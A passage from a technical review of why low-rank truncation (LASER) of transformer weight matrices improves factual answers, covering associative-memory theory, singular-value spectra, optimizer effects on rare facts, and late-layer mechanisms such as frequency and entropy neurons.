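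Chen and colleagues prove that both preferences appear after one gradient step on the attention matrix. The differences in attention score are at least of order 1/N³ for the first preference and 1/N⁴ for the second. At N = 1,000, these bounds are of order 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻¹², ignoring constants that depend on the learning rate and the length of earlier training. Attention weights are still practically equal after this step. The theorem therefore shows the direction in which attention starts to move, while the evidence that it ends up ignoring generic tokens comes from the trained model.

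The proof also assumes unlimited data and a generic-token probability of exactly α throughout, and the experiment meets neither assumption. The trained model's probability for the generic token overshot to nearly 1 within about five steps before returning to 0.5. During the overshoot, the error for that token has the opposite sign, so training pushes its probability down in every layer.

The proof also requires α to be at most about 0.38, while the experiment used 0.5. Above 0.38, the first step still favors copying because, although it lowers the link from a context token to itself, it lowers the links to the other ordinary tokens by more. For any α below 1, the link to itself ends up higher than those links by (1 − α)²/N², and softmax depends only on such differences. The limit on α therefore probably just makes the proof easier.

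An appendix to the paper gives a separate argument for the period when the feed-forward layer is still learning the generic token. During this time, the value matrix also learns weak links from context tokens to the generic token, which are strongest for the tokens that occur most often in contexts. Because the generic token occurs only α times as often as an average ordinary token, attending to it does less to predict another generic token than attending elsewhere, so attention moves away from it.

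Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this argument gives the opposite result if the generic token is more common in the context than other tokens. This is a serious limitation for a theory about "the", the most common word in English. The proof of Theorem 2 is different because it starts after the error for the generic token has gone, but it uses the same data, in which the generic token is frequent as a final answer and rare everywhere else. Chen and colleagues leave to future work a proof that also covers common generic tokens.

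### From the toy model to ordinary text

A language model normally learns from its predictions at every position, not just those after one trigger. The trigger appears at only about one position in N, so the feed-forward signal for the generic token falls from α to about α/N. Over all positions, the generic token comes next less often than the model's initial predicted probability of 1/(N + 1), so attention's equal-weight average slightly lowers its logit, by about (1 − α)/N². By this estimate, which again is not from the paper, the feed-forward layer keeps its advantage for patterns that depend on the last token.

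Feed-forward layers' advantage is smaller for a word that is common everywhere. Real contexts overlap much more than the theorem's uniformly random ones because they share common words. If one token makes up 5% of every context, it adds 0.05² = 0.0025 to the overlap between two contexts' averages. With a vocabulary of 50,000, this would reduce attention's disadvantage from a factor of 50,000 to at most 400. So an early preference for "the" regardless of context could be less confined to feed-forward layers than a preference for "the" after "in".

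Real models can also store bigrams in the direct route from the embedding matrix to the unembedding matrix. Chen and colleagues keep both matrices fixed at random values, so this route can't learn anything. In a normal language model both matrices are trained. The direct route then should have much the same advantage over attention as a feed-forward layer, because it also uses only the current token. The theorem compares one feed-forward matrix with one attention layer, so it doesn't predict how the pattern would be divided between the direct route and the many feed-forward layers of a model like GPT-J.

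The split also depends on which layers the model has. When Chen and colleagues trained the two-layer model without feed-forward layers, the attention matrices learned the generic token because no other remaining weights could. Attention can therefore store a frequent pattern, and the feed-forward layers store it in the full model only because they learn it first.

Wang and Sato (2024), in *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head*, study a later stage, when a two-layer transformer has already learned the bigrams in pretraining. They analyze the attention layers' weight matrices as associative memories and calculate how the resulting logits balance the learned bigrams against information from the prompt. When both sources supply a prediction, this balance determines the model's answer.

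## When a frequent pattern ends up in small singular directions

LASER keeps the strongest pieces of the matrix, yet on prompts like the one about Madrid it removes the preference for "the". A frequent pattern like this should be one of the strongest pieces, because gradient descent pushes the weights the same way each time the pattern occurs in the training text, and these pushes add up.

Chen and colleagues prove that, for a matrix with only two inputs, a frequent token can end up in the smallest singular direction. With more inputs, the result can reverse, depending on whether the frequent pattern has its own input and how much the inputs have in common.

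### Separate pairs and shared outputs

"Barack" followed by "Obama" is a separate pair because few other inputs lead to "Obama". In a linear associative memory with orthogonal vectors, such a pair has its own outer product, and its singular value is the strength of the association.

"The" follows "in", "of", "to" and many longer phrases, so all these inputs share an output. As in the earlier example with 100 inputs, the outer products of these associations merge into one. If there are N associations of strength c, the merged component has a singular value of c√N.

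Frequency raises the singular value in both cases, but for different reasons. A separate pair grows faster the more often it occurs. A shared output gets a large component because many inputs contribute to it, even if each one is rare. "The" after "in" is a mixture of the two. It is a separate pair if the layer's input represents only the last word, and a shared output if the input also represents the city or person that the sentence is about.

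### Two inputs and one generic token

The theorem concerns the transformer that Chen and colleagues trained without feed-forward layers, so attention had to learn the generic token. Training placed the token in directions of the value matrix with small singular values. If the generic token was rare enough in training, truncating the matrix removed the token and kept the right answers.

To explain this, they reduce the value matrix to a linear associative memory. It has two inputs, each with its own answer, and a generic token that replaces the answer with probability α. The input vectors have length one and are at right angles to each other, and the same is true of the output vectors. The matrix starts at zero and learns by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. They truncate the matrix only after training.

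The theorem states that for α between 0.2 and 0.4, the full matrix ends up giving the generic token a probability of α. Under the matrix's rank-one approximation, that token's probability falls in proportion to t^(−1/2), where t is the training time.

Symmetry makes this easy to check. The two inputs play the same role, so three numbers describe all the logits:

```
                 input 1   input 2
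answer 1            a         b
answer 2            b         a
generic token       c         c
```

The errors p − y for any input sum to zero, and the matrix starts at zero, so a + b + c = 0. Multiplying the matrix by (1, −1) gives (a − b, b − a, 0), which is a − b times as long as the input. Multiplying it by (1, 1) gives (−c, −c, 2c), which is √3|c| times as long. The singular values are therefore a − b and √3|c|. The first component separates the two answers, and the second favours the generic token whatever the input.

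Suppose α = 0.3 and training has reached a − b = 6. The generic token has a probability of 0.3 if c is about 1.44, so the singular values are 6 and about 2.5. For input 1, the matrix and its two components then give these logits and probabilities:

```
                  answer 1  answer 2  generic   P(answer 1)  P(generic)
full matrix         2.28     -3.72     1.44        0.70         0.30
large component     3.00     -3.00     0           0.95         0.05
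small component    -0.72     -0.72     1.44        0.09         0.81
```

Sharma and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-J. The large component alone produces the right answer, the small one alone produces the common word, and removing the small one improves the model's answers.

a − b grows like the logarithm of the training time t. After truncation, the generic token's probability is about e^(−(a−b)/2), so it falls roughly as t^(−1/2), and halving it takes four times as much training.

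The proof assumes that the generic token has the smaller component, and the symmetry confirms this, but the difference is modest. As b becomes more negative, c must grow to keep the sum at zero, and √3|c| approaches 58% of a − b.

### Four inputs or more

Chen and colleagues describe using two inputs as a simplification that is easy to extend. The generic token has its own direction with any number of inputs, but that direction may not have the smallest singular value.

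The same symmetry argument works for N inputs, although this calculation isn't in the paper. Each input gives its own answer a logit of a, each of the other N − 1 answers b, and the generic token c, with a + (N − 1)b + c = 0. The N − 1 components that distinguish the answers each have a singular value of a − b, and the generic token's component has a singular value of √(N + 1)|c|. In the long run, the ratio of the generic token's singular value to a − b approaches (N − 1)/√(N + 1).

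The table shows the singular values for α = 0.3 and a − b = 6, assuming that the full matrix already gives the generic token the right probability.

| Inputs | Each answer component | Generic token's component | Long-run ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 2.5 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 6 | 4.7 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 6 | 6.5 | 1.34 |
| 10 | 6 | 13.8 | 2.71 |
| 100 | 6 | 52.9 | 9.85 |

With four or more inputs, the generic token eventually has the largest component. Truncation then removes the answers first, which is the opposite of what LASER does. With 100 inputs, the rank-one approximation gives the generic token a 67% probability on every input and the right answer 0.3%.

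With three inputs, the borderline case, the ratio approaches 1, but the generic token's singular value stays below the others by a fixed amount, 1.5 ln((1 − α)/α), which is 5.2 for α = 0.03. Chen and colleagues simulated this case with α = 0.03 and random vectors in 8 or 12 dimensions. Over 20 runs, the rank-two approximation usually had a lower loss than the full matrix on data without the generic token, and did so more reliably in 12 dimensions. The simulation agrees with the calculation, but its settings fall just short of the point where the order of the singular values changes.

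The paper's appendix includes a caveat that for many inputs, α determines whether the generic token's direction is the smallest. By the calculation above, α mainly determines how long it stays the smallest. With four inputs and α = 0.03, the generic token's component becomes the largest only once a − b exceeds about 18, which practical training would hardly reach because a − b grows logarithmically. With ten inputs, this happens at about 6, which is much easier to reach.

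### Inputs with a common part

The theorem omits a term that could restore the result for many inputs. In the model that Chen and colleagues start from, the value matrix receives the answer's embedding plus an average of the context, which for long contexts is the same vector in every sequence. They drop this average because it only adds a fixed offset to the logits. But the offset can differ between output tokens, so it could favour the generic token by itself.

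A vector shared by every input also lets a component with a small singular value have a large effect, because one direction then overlaps strongly with all the inputs. If the N inputs were all orthogonal instead, each would have an overlap of only 1/√N with their average direction, so the matrix would need a large singular value there to raise the generic token.

Suppose each input is eᵢ + mf, where f is a common vector of length one, orthogonal to all the eᵢ, and m is its weight. For gradient descent from zero, the singular values of the answer components stay at a − b, and that of the generic token's component becomes

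√(N + 1)|c| / √(1 + Nm²)

The paper doesn't give this formula either. If the common part is as long as the distinct part (m = 1), the value is |c|. With 100 inputs, it falls from 52.9 to 5.3, below the answer components' value of 6. For large N, the generic token ends up in the smallest singular direction if m is greater than about 1.

The ten-city example from earlier has inputs of this kind, because each is the vector for "in" plus an equally long vector for the city. Its singular values develop as follows:

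| Step | Component for "the" | Each of the nine components that tell the cities apart |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| 50 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| 200 | 3.5 | 4.2 |

The component for "the" starts out by far the largest but is the smallest from about step 70. Its growth slows once "the" reaches its correct probability, while the other components keep growing, lowering the probability of the wrong countries. Removing the smallest component at step 200 lowers the probability of "the" after "Madrid is located in" from 50% to 2% and raises that of "Spain" from 44% to 86%.

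Inputs to real feed-forward layers may not have this much in common. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025, *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*) extracted the input and output vectors of 3,000 CounterFact facts from five layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The average angles between vectors of different facts were close to 90 degrees. If each input had a common part as long as its distinct part, the angle between inputs would be 60 degrees.

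This counts against the explanation, but it doesn't rule it out. CounterFact prompts end in different words, so an average over all of them could hide groups of prompts with much more in common. Also, the deepest of the five layers is the 25th of 32, while GPT-J's best cut on CounterFact is in its last block.

### Separate pairs under gradient descent

When pairs are separate, more frequent pairs get larger singular values. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *Muon in Associative Memory Learning* that the average gradient of a linear associative memory weights each pair's error by pⱼ, the frequency of its input j. All errors are about the same size at first, so the singular values of the first gradient are close to the frequencies pⱼ. After one step, a pair that occurs 100 times as often as another has a singular value about 100 times as large.

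The ratio shrinks later in training. Li and colleagues prove that, without noise, the loss on fact j falls in proportion to 1/(pⱼt). The right answer's lead in logits is therefore roughly ln(pⱼt), and a fact that is 100 times as frequent has a lead larger by ln 100, or about 4.6. If the frequent fact's lead is 10, the rare fact's lead is about 5.4. Frequent facts still have the larger singular values, so truncation would remove rare facts first.

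Accuracy on rare facts can suffer severely. Wang and colleagues analyze a single training step from zero on two groups of facts, one more frequent than the other. Suppose there are 1,000 facts and a fifth of them make up 80% of the training data, so each common fact appears 16 times as often as each rare one. A step large enough to give the right answer a 90% probability on the common facts gives it less than 0.2% on the rare ones, compared with 0.1% from guessing.

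Rare words show the same delay in trained networks. In *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) found that gradient descent reduces the loss on infrequent words more slowly than on frequent ones. They reproduced the effect in image classifiers and linear models by making some classes much rarer than others, so the delay is probably caused by class frequency rather than anything specific to language or transformers.

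### How the optimizer changes the link

Most language models are trained with Adam or a close variant. Without its running averages, Adam becomes sign descent, which moves every weight by the same amount, up or down depending on the sign of its gradient. Kunstner and colleagues prove that sign descent avoids gradient descent's slow convergence on rare classes.

Muon goes further, because it sets all nonzero singular values of the update to 1. For separate pairs, this almost completely removes the factor pⱼ. Li and colleagues prove that, without noise, the loss on every fact then falls exponentially at about the same rate, however rare the fact is.

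Muon also removes most of the head start that gradient descent gives a shared output. In the ten-city example, the first step of gradient descent raised the logit of "the" after the Madrid prompt by 0.45 and left the logit of "Spain" unchanged. A Muon step of size 1, using the average gradient over all ten cities, raises the logit of "the" by 1 and that of "Spain" by 0.8.

The table compares the three kinds of optimizer. The first row comes from Wang and colleagues' one-step theorem, where r is below 1 and shrinks as the data become more unbalanced. The other rows come from their experiment with a 160-million-parameter transformer that answered questions about more than 200,000 invented people, some of whom appeared in training far more often than others.

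| | Gradient descent | Adam | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-learned of K facts once the best is learned (theory) | Probability of order K^(r−1) | From nearly as good as the best down to order K^(−0.3), depending on the embeddings | Nearly as good as the best |
| Common people (experiment, gradient descent with momentum) | Near-perfect | Near-perfect | Near-perfect |
| Rare people (experiment, gradient descent with momentum) | Worst | Better | Best |

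Adam's result depends on the embeddings because Adam treats each weight separately. Sign descent can treat facts equally if they use different coordinates, but when their coordinates overlap, the frequent facts can determine most of the signs. This happened in Li and colleagues' simulation of 100 facts in ten frequency groups, where sign descent failed to learn the rare facts. AdamW, a common variant of Adam, oscillated and didn't learn the groups evenly either. Rescaling the whole gradient to a fixed length made gradient descent faster, but it still learned the groups less evenly than Muon, so step size alone doesn't explain Muon's advantage.

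The choice of optimizer matters most for the matrices that resemble associative memories. Wang and colleagues trained a transformer of the same size on web text and compared the loss on held-out text after 10,000 steps. The loss was 3.92 with Adam throughout and 3.57 with Muon on all attention and feed-forward matrices. Using Muon only for the feed-forward layers and the value and output matrices of attention gave 3.59, nearly the full improvement, while using it only for the query and key matrices gave 3.89.

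Real facts far outnumber the dimensions of a layer, so their vectors can't all be orthogonal. *Sharp Capacity Scaling of Spectral Optimizers in Learning Associative Memory* (Kim, Nichani and colleagues, 2026) therefore represents facts with random vectors in d dimensions. The i-th most common fact has a frequency proportional to i^(−s), with s greater than 1. Given a large enough batch, one step of gradient descent recovers about the d^(1/(2s)) most common facts, and one step of Muon about d^(1+1/(2s)), ignoring logarithmic factors. At GPT-J's width of 4,096 and s = 1.5, these numbers are 16 and about 65,000. Muon's advantage is mainly early, though, since in a simplified analysis of many steps both methods approach the same limit, on the order of d² facts.

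With small batches, Muon can't balance facts it hasn't seen. *When and How Does Muon Precondition* gives an exact threshold for two facts and no momentum. Their leads in logits grow at the same rate only if the batch size exceeds

ln 2 / (−ln(1 − p))

where p is the frequency of the rarer one. For small p this is about 0.69/p, so a fact that makes up one in a million training examples needs a batch of roughly 700,000. If answers are also noisy, an approximate analysis near the optimum gives Muon a learning rate for each fact proportional to √p, compared with p for gradient descent. A 100-fold difference in frequency then becomes a 10-fold difference in speed.

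The same paper lists DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Kimi K3 among recent models trained with variants of Muon. The LASER experiments used models that are older than Muon, so the results may not carry over to these recent models.

### What the spectra of trained matrices look like

Measurements on trained networks mostly support the idea that what a network learns early and strongly ends up in large singular directions. Yunis and colleagues (2024; also a chapter of *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, 2026) found that large singular values grew disproportionately fast during training and that the top singular vectors settled well before the end. This happened without the alignment between neighbouring layers that several theories assume, so those theories can't be the full explanation.

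A weak pattern may not get its own singular direction. *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics* (2026) treats training as a signal that grows inside a random matrix, and describes a transition at which isolated singular values separate from the random bulk. For an n × n matrix of random numbers with standard deviation s, an added outer product produces a singular value outside the bulk only if its strength exceeds s√n. A weaker one is mixed with the noise across many singular directions. In *From SGD to Spectra*, Olsen, Fatehmanesh and colleagues (2025) derive a similar spectrum, a bulk with a tail of large values, from the randomness of gradient descent, and report that it matches the spectra of small transformers.

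If rare facts fall below that threshold, LASER removes them along with the randomness left over from the matrix's initialization, so truncation should hurt rare facts most.

Studies of Muon seem to disagree about how evenly it spreads the singular values. Wang and colleagues found that Muon consistently produces more even singular values than Adam in the value, output and feed-forward matrices. *NuMuon* (2026) reports that weights trained with Muon remain strongly low-rank throughout training.

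Part of the disagreement may come from how rank is measured. *NuMuon* uses the stable rank, the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest square. The other study's measures include the effective rank, which is based on the entropy of the squared singular values. For a matrix with one singular value of 10 and a hundred of 1, the stable rank is 2 and the effective rank is 20. A single shared output could produce a matrix like this. Weights can also have more even singular values than weights trained with Adam and still be far from full rank.

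The evidence on whether small directions contain useful information is also mixed. *Spectrally Targeted Muon* (2026) concludes that the small singular values of the momentum, a running average of the gradients, are not noise. *HTMuon* (2026) compares exact Muon with the usual approximation, which gives some directions less weight. The approximation had lower perplexity in models with 60 and 135 million parameters, which the paper attributes to the reduced weight on directions dominated by noise. Both results concern updates during training, so they don't establish what the small directions of a trained weight matrix contain.

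A flatter spectrum is not always better. In *The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon* (2026), Muon kept the stable rank higher than AdamW did in a small language model and had a lower validation loss, but AdamW performed better in a small image classifier.

### Rare facts and LASER

Gradient descent on separate pairs puts rare facts in the small singular directions, but removing those directions, as LASER does, helps most with rare facts. At least three explanations could reconcile these results.

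The simplest explanation, already suggested for GPT-J, is that earlier layers supply the rare facts and the truncated layer only masks them. If so, the frequency argument may be correct within each matrix but irrelevant to the gain from truncation. The LASER results fit this explanation but don't show where the rare facts are.

The optimizer could also weaken the link between frequency and singular value. Kunstner and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both found experimentally that Adam learns rare classes better than gradient descent does. Rare facts may therefore have larger singular components in GPT-J, but this is only an inference. Even if they do, that would explain why truncation might spare rare facts, but not why it removes "the".

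A common part in the inputs would explain the removal of "the", as it does in the ten-city example, but the angles measured in Llama-3 suggest that the common part may be too small in the middle layers. It also can't fully explain LASER. Truncation helps in the example because it removes one component out of ten and keeps the nine that distinguish the cities. But GPT-J's best cut removes 99% of the components, which in an associative memory would delete nearly all the facts along with "the". So this explanation only works alongside the first one, with the answers coming from somewhere else.

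The biography experiment would be a good setting for a direct test, because the frequency of every fact is known and all three optimizers used the same data. Wang and colleagues measured accuracy by frequency in that experiment and the evenness of the singular values in their web-text models, but neither measurement shows which facts lie in which directions. One could measure how much each singular component of U_out in the biography models adds to the logits of common and rare answers. If frequency determines the singular value, rare answers should depend on small components most under gradient descent and least under Muon.

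## Why the effect appears in later layers

The arguments so far apply equally to early and late layers. They can explain why a feed-forward layer learns to predict "the", and when that prediction ends up in small singular components, but not why LASER's best cuts tend to be in later layers. The position of those cuts is also less regular than the phrase "later layers" suggests.

### Where the best cuts are

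The table shows the layer of the best cut Sharma and colleagues found for each model and dataset. Layers are numbered from 1, and the brackets give the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Dataset | RoBERTa (12 layers) | GPT-J (28 layers) | Llama 2 7B (32 layers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 9 (+2.0) | 28 (+10.9) | 29 (+2.0) |
| WikidataQA | 8 (+2.7) | 28 (+14.1) | 28 (+2.5) |
| HotPotQA | 3 (+0.6) | 28 (−0.1) | 28 (+0.7) |
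| FEVER | 4 (+2.3) | 25 (+6.0) | 31 (+5.2) |
| Bias in Bios, gender | 10 (+6.2) | 15 (+26.6) | 25 (+12.9) |
| Bias in Bios, profession | 4 (+8.0) | 19 (+6.5) | 31 (+1.7) |
| Epistemic Reasoning | 2 (+4.7) | 27 (+1.2) | 29 (+18.6) |
| TruthfulQA | 1 (0.0) | 8 (+0.7) | 31 (+5.7) |

Llama 2 fits the claim best, with all eight cuts in the last quarter of the model. If every layer were equally likely and the datasets were independent, this would happen about once in 65,000 tries. GPT-J has five of its eight cuts in the last quarter, but its largest gain comes from a cut in the 15th layer, in the middle of the model. The cut in its 8th layer gained less than a point, so its location is weak evidence.

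For GPT-J, the best cut for each of the three datasets with open answers (the first three rows) is in the last block, though HotPotQA gained nothing from it. The best cuts for the datasets with fixed labels range from the 8th layer to the 27th. A common word can only rank first when the answer is open, so the last block may be where GPT-J's tendency to predict common words does the most harm. Llama 2 doesn't show this pattern, since its best cuts for open answers are in layers 28 and 29, slightly earlier than most of its others.

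RoBERTa is the exception, with five of its eight best cuts in the first third of the model. Its cuts are also much milder. Seven keep at least 40% of the matrix's rank, while six of GPT-J's eight keep only 1%. RoBERTa's eighth cut, on TruthfulQA, changed nothing. The same procedure may therefore help RoBERTa through a different effect.

Chen and colleagues searched for the best layer in other models. On factual prompts such as the one about Madrid, the best layer was the last one in Pythia-1B, Pythia-1.4B and Pythia-2.8B. On the task with two names, it was the 22nd of 24 layers in Pythia-410M and the 11th of 16 in Pythia-1B. They also truncated each of the last four layers of GPT-2 small on a single sentence about Mary and John. They report that the probabilities of "the" and "them" clearly dropped after truncating layer 9, 10 or 11, but not after truncating layer 12, the last.

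In models that predict the next token, the best layer to cut is usually a late one, but often not the last, and it depends on the task.

### How much damage a cut does

A search for the best cut selects the layer where the gain most exceeds the damage, and the damage depends on depth. An early layer's output feeds into every later block, so a change there can disrupt all the computation that follows. Only the final rescaling and the unembedding come after the last feed-forward layer, so a change to that layer has fewer later steps to disrupt.

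Suppose truncating any layer adds 5 points of accuracy by removing a preference for common words, but also does damage that falls steadily from 20 points at the first layer to zero at the last. Truncation then lowers accuracy in the first three quarters of the model and raises it in the last quarter, even though every layer holds the same amount of harmful content. GPT-J's results on CounterFact look much like this, since truncating feed-forward matrices goes from harmful to helpful at around layer 20 of 28. Truncating several layers at once gives a larger gain, which also suggests that the harmful content is spread across more than one layer.

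Effective rank may be another reason a late cut does less damage. Sharma and colleagues found that GPT-J's feed-forward matrices have a lower effective rank in later layers than in earlier ones, so the largest components make up more of a late matrix. As a rough illustration, suppose we keep the 40 largest components of a matrix of rank 4,096. They hold 9% of the sum of squared singular values if the i-th singular value is proportional to i^(−1/4), and 48% if it is proportional to i^(−1/2).

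However, truncating a matrix without doing much damage does not necessarily improve the model. Severely truncating GPT-J's attention matrices also does little damage, yet on CounterFact it typically produces smaller gains than truncating the feed-forward matrices. If redundancy were enough to make truncation helpful, truncating the attention matrices should help about as much. Low damage can explain why a gain becomes visible in late layers, but it does not explain what in those layers produces the gain.

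### Overthinking

Other work has found that late layers can make a good answer worse. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave models classification problems with up to 40 worked examples, using either the right labels or a version in which every class had the label of a different class. They used the logit lens to see what the model would answer if it stopped at an earlier layer. This method applies the final normalization and the unembedding to the residual stream after that layer.

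Halawi and colleagues found that accuracy was similar with right and wrong examples in the early layers, then diverged at what they call a critical layer. In GPT-J, this happened between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. With wrong examples, accuracy then fell, which they call overthinking, and stopping after layer 16 gave better answers than running the whole model on all but one dataset.

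To find the cause, Halawi and colleagues removed the attention or feed-forward parts of all late layers, those after layer 16 in GPT-J, 30 in GPT-2 XL and 32 in GPT-NeoX. The table shows average accuracy in percent over 14 datasets, with standard errors of about 1.5 points.

| Model and labels in the examples | Full model | No late attention | No late feed-forward | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
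| GPT-J, wrong | 37.4 | 47.6 | 38.0 | 47.7 |
| GPT-J, right | 65.5 | 64.5 | 65.8 | 64.0 |
| GPT-2 XL, wrong | 42.0 | 46.1 | 42.9 | 44.6 |
| GPT-2 XL, right | 54.2 | 54.1 | 52.5 | 53.7 |
| GPT-NeoX, wrong | 45.2 | 44.4 | 44.8 | 46.1 |
| GPT-NeoX, right | 61.7 | 60.9 | 56.8 | 62.2 |

In GPT-J, removing the late attention layers produced nearly all of the improvement, and removing the late feed-forward layers produced almost none. Halawi and colleagues traced the problem to attention heads that copy the wrong labels from earlier examples. Removing five such heads narrowed the performance gap between right and wrong examples by an average of 38.9%. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025), a study of models that learn off-by-one addition from examples, also traces the handling of false examples to groups of attention heads.

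Overthinking depends on false information in the prompt, which CounterFact questions don't contain. It is therefore a different effect from the one LASER produces, although in both cases a better answer exists before the last layer.

The experiment does show that late feed-forward layers can be almost irrelevant to choosing a label in one model but matter in another. With correct labels, GPT-J lost no accuracy when all its feed-forward layers after the 16th were removed. GPT-NeoX lost about five points in the same test, but none when its late attention was also removed, perhaps because its late attention and feed-forward layers depend on each other.

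Halawi and colleagues' scoring method also limits the comparison with LASER. With two labels, they count an answer as correct if the right label's probability is above its median over the dataset. A layer that raised one label's probability by the same amount on every question would raise the median too, so its effect would cancel out. If late feed-forward layers mainly add a constant preference for some tokens, this measure would not capture most of their effect.

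### Writing directly to the output

One proposed reason the effect appears in later layers is that the last layers write almost directly to the unembedding. A correction for word frequency should therefore be easy to learn there.

Residual connections carry the same error signal to every block, so early in training it pushes all feed-forward layers toward predicting common words. The last layer has an advantage because no later block can cancel or distort what it has learned. Its more direct connection to the output gives it no obvious advantage on its own.

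If directness were the main cause, the last layer should usually be the best place to cut. It is for factual prompts in Pythia and open answers in GPT-J, but not for the name task in either Pythia model, and none of Llama 2's eight best cuts is in its last layer. RoBERTa's early cuts are easier to reconcile with directness as the main cause, because RoBERTa has another trained layer between its last block and the unembedding.

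In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024), Stolfo, Wu and colleagues looked for neurons in the last layer that adjust predictions according to token frequency. For each token in the vocabulary of Pythia-410M, they took the logarithm of its frequency in the Pile and subtracted the average over all tokens. The resulting list of numbers is a direction, and shifting the logits along it raises those of common tokens and lowers those of rare ones. If "the" is 1,000 times as common as "Spain", adding 0.1 times this list to the logits doubles the probability of "the" relative to "Spain", since 1,000^0.1 is about 2.

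Stolfo and colleagues then fixed each neuron at its average activation and measured how much the loss changed. They repeated this while holding the logits constant along the frequency direction. For some neurons, much of the effect disappeared, which means these neurons had been acting through word frequency. They call them token frequency neurons and also found them in GPT-2 small and Pythia-1B.

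The neuron that Stolfo and colleagues examined most closely in Pythia-410M suppresses common tokens and promotes rare ones, which is the opposite of what the explanation seems to need. Yet when this neuron is more active, the model's predictions move towards the overall word frequencies. They infer that the model, on average, gives common tokens more probability than their true frequency warrants, so lowering that probability brings its predictions closer to the true frequencies.

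On this account, the excess of common words exists even without the neuron, which reduces it. In the same model, the best cut for the name task was in the 22nd layer, two layers before the neuron. The preference for "the" could come from slightly earlier layers, with part of the last layer correcting it. Evidence from one neuron and one task is not enough to establish this, and the two studies used different prompts.

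LASER's effect on the Madrid prompt only roughly matches a shift along the frequency direction, because the logit of "a" fell slightly more than that of "the", although "the" is more common. A simple way to test whether truncation removes a general preference for common words would be to compare the change in each token's logit with the token's frequency.

Stolfo and colleagues studied only last layers, because earlier layers can act through the layers after them. Their results show that token frequency neurons exist in last layers, but not whether they are more common there than in earlier layers.

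### Lowering confidence in a finished answer

A second reason to expect late layers to behave differently is that a model can only adjust its confidence in an answer once it has one. Cross-entropy loss rewards this adjustment because it heavily penalizes confident wrong predictions. The loss is 6.9 when the right token has a probability of 0.1%, and 3.0 when the probability is 5%.

Stolfo and colleagues found neurons in the last layer that lower the model's confidence without favouring any token. These *entropy neurons* have large output weights, but the weights point along directions that the unembedding maps almost to zero. In GPT-2 small, the residual stream has 768 dimensions, and the unembedding's singular values drop close to zero at about the 755th. Writing a vector into the remaining directions hardly affects the logits directly, but it increases the stream's norm, so the final normalization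 divides the whole stream by a larger number. All the logits then shrink together, which flattens the probabilities.

To test this mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues set six entropy neurons and 100 random neurons to their average activations, both with the normalization free to respond and with it held fixed. Holding it fixed made no significant difference for the random neurons but a substantial one for the entropy neurons, where in some cases only a small part of the effect remained. They found entropy neurons in models up to the size of Llama 2 7B.

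These neurons also respond to the output of earlier layers. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 small a random 100-token passage twice in a row. On the second pass, the model can copy the first and becomes very confident. Limiting one entropy neuron to its average first-pass activation reduced the entropy of the predictions by up to 70%, so the neuron had been limiting the model's confidence. Disabling three attention heads that detect repetition lowered the neuron's activity almost to its first-pass level. This is good evidence that the last layer adjusts confidence after earlier layers have computed an answer.

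Entropy neurons don't explain LASER's gains in accuracy, because rescaling all the logits never changes which token ranks first. They could at most affect the changes in loss, including cases where accuracy rose and loss worsened. Their large output weights probably also put them among the large components of U_out, which LASER keeps, though truncating U_in could still change when they activate.

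### Suppression of the right answer

Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, describe a late-layer effect that does change the competition between tokens. They combined 15 countries with 15 prompts such as "As we all know, the capital of X is" and used the logit lens to track the capital's probability through GPT-2 small. The probability rose in the 11th of the model's 12 blocks, then fell sharply in the last.

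The capital's probability fell from 13.4% after the last attention layer to 5.5% after the last feed-forward layer. That one feed-forward layer reduced the capital's odds against all other tokens by a factor of about 2.6.

Attention contributed at least as much to the decline. Most heads in the last block attended to the first position in the prompt, and some of those heads output common tokens such as "the", "and" and a comma. When Lv and colleagues made the heads attend only to the final position, the capital's probability after attention rose from 13.4% to 31.7%.

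A linear regression modeled the feed-forward layer's output as a weighted sum of its inputs plus a vector b that is the same for all prompts. Subtracting b raised the capital's final probability from 15.5% to 25.9%, compared with 5.5% before either change.

This is the closest evidence on late layers to LASER. A fact is available before the last block, the last block lowers its probability, and removing part of the block's output raises it again. Lv and colleagues report that both changes also work in other models, including OPT-1.3B and Llama 2 7B.

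They interpret the effect as a defence against overconfidence, in which b pushes the stream towards the average of all unembedding rows, weighted by word frequency. But b is the same for every prompt, so it can't vary with the model's confidence. All the prompts in this task end in "is", and the model tended to give "safe" continuations such as "not". So b could equally be what the layer has learned to predict after "is", which would make it a distributional association in the sense of Chen and colleagues.

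The evidence for the average-token interpretation is also uneven. In GPT-2 small, b and the average row have a cosine similarity of 0.93. This could partly reflect a component that all unembedding rows share, which raises every logit equally and so doesn't affect probabilities. For GPT-2 medium and large, Lv and colleagues projected b onto the plane of the average row and the right answer's row, and found cosines of 0.98 and 0.66 with the direction from the answer to the average. A random direction in a plane would have a cosine at least that high 7% and 27% of the time, respectively. In GPT-2 small, the corresponding similarity was relatively low. Lv and colleagues call the hypothesis about the last feed-forward layer anecdotal, because they could test it only in the GPT-2 family.

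One or two worked examples in the prompt made the final decline smaller, much as further examples removed LASER's benefit on arithmetic problems.

Confidence and suppression in the last block do not explain GPT-J's large gain on the gender task, where the best cut is in the 15th layer. A cut there may change how the model interprets the question, since that layer comes just after the point where GPT-J's accuracy diverged in the overthinking experiments. This is speculative because the gender task has no worked examples.

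### Two feed-forward layers in a toy model

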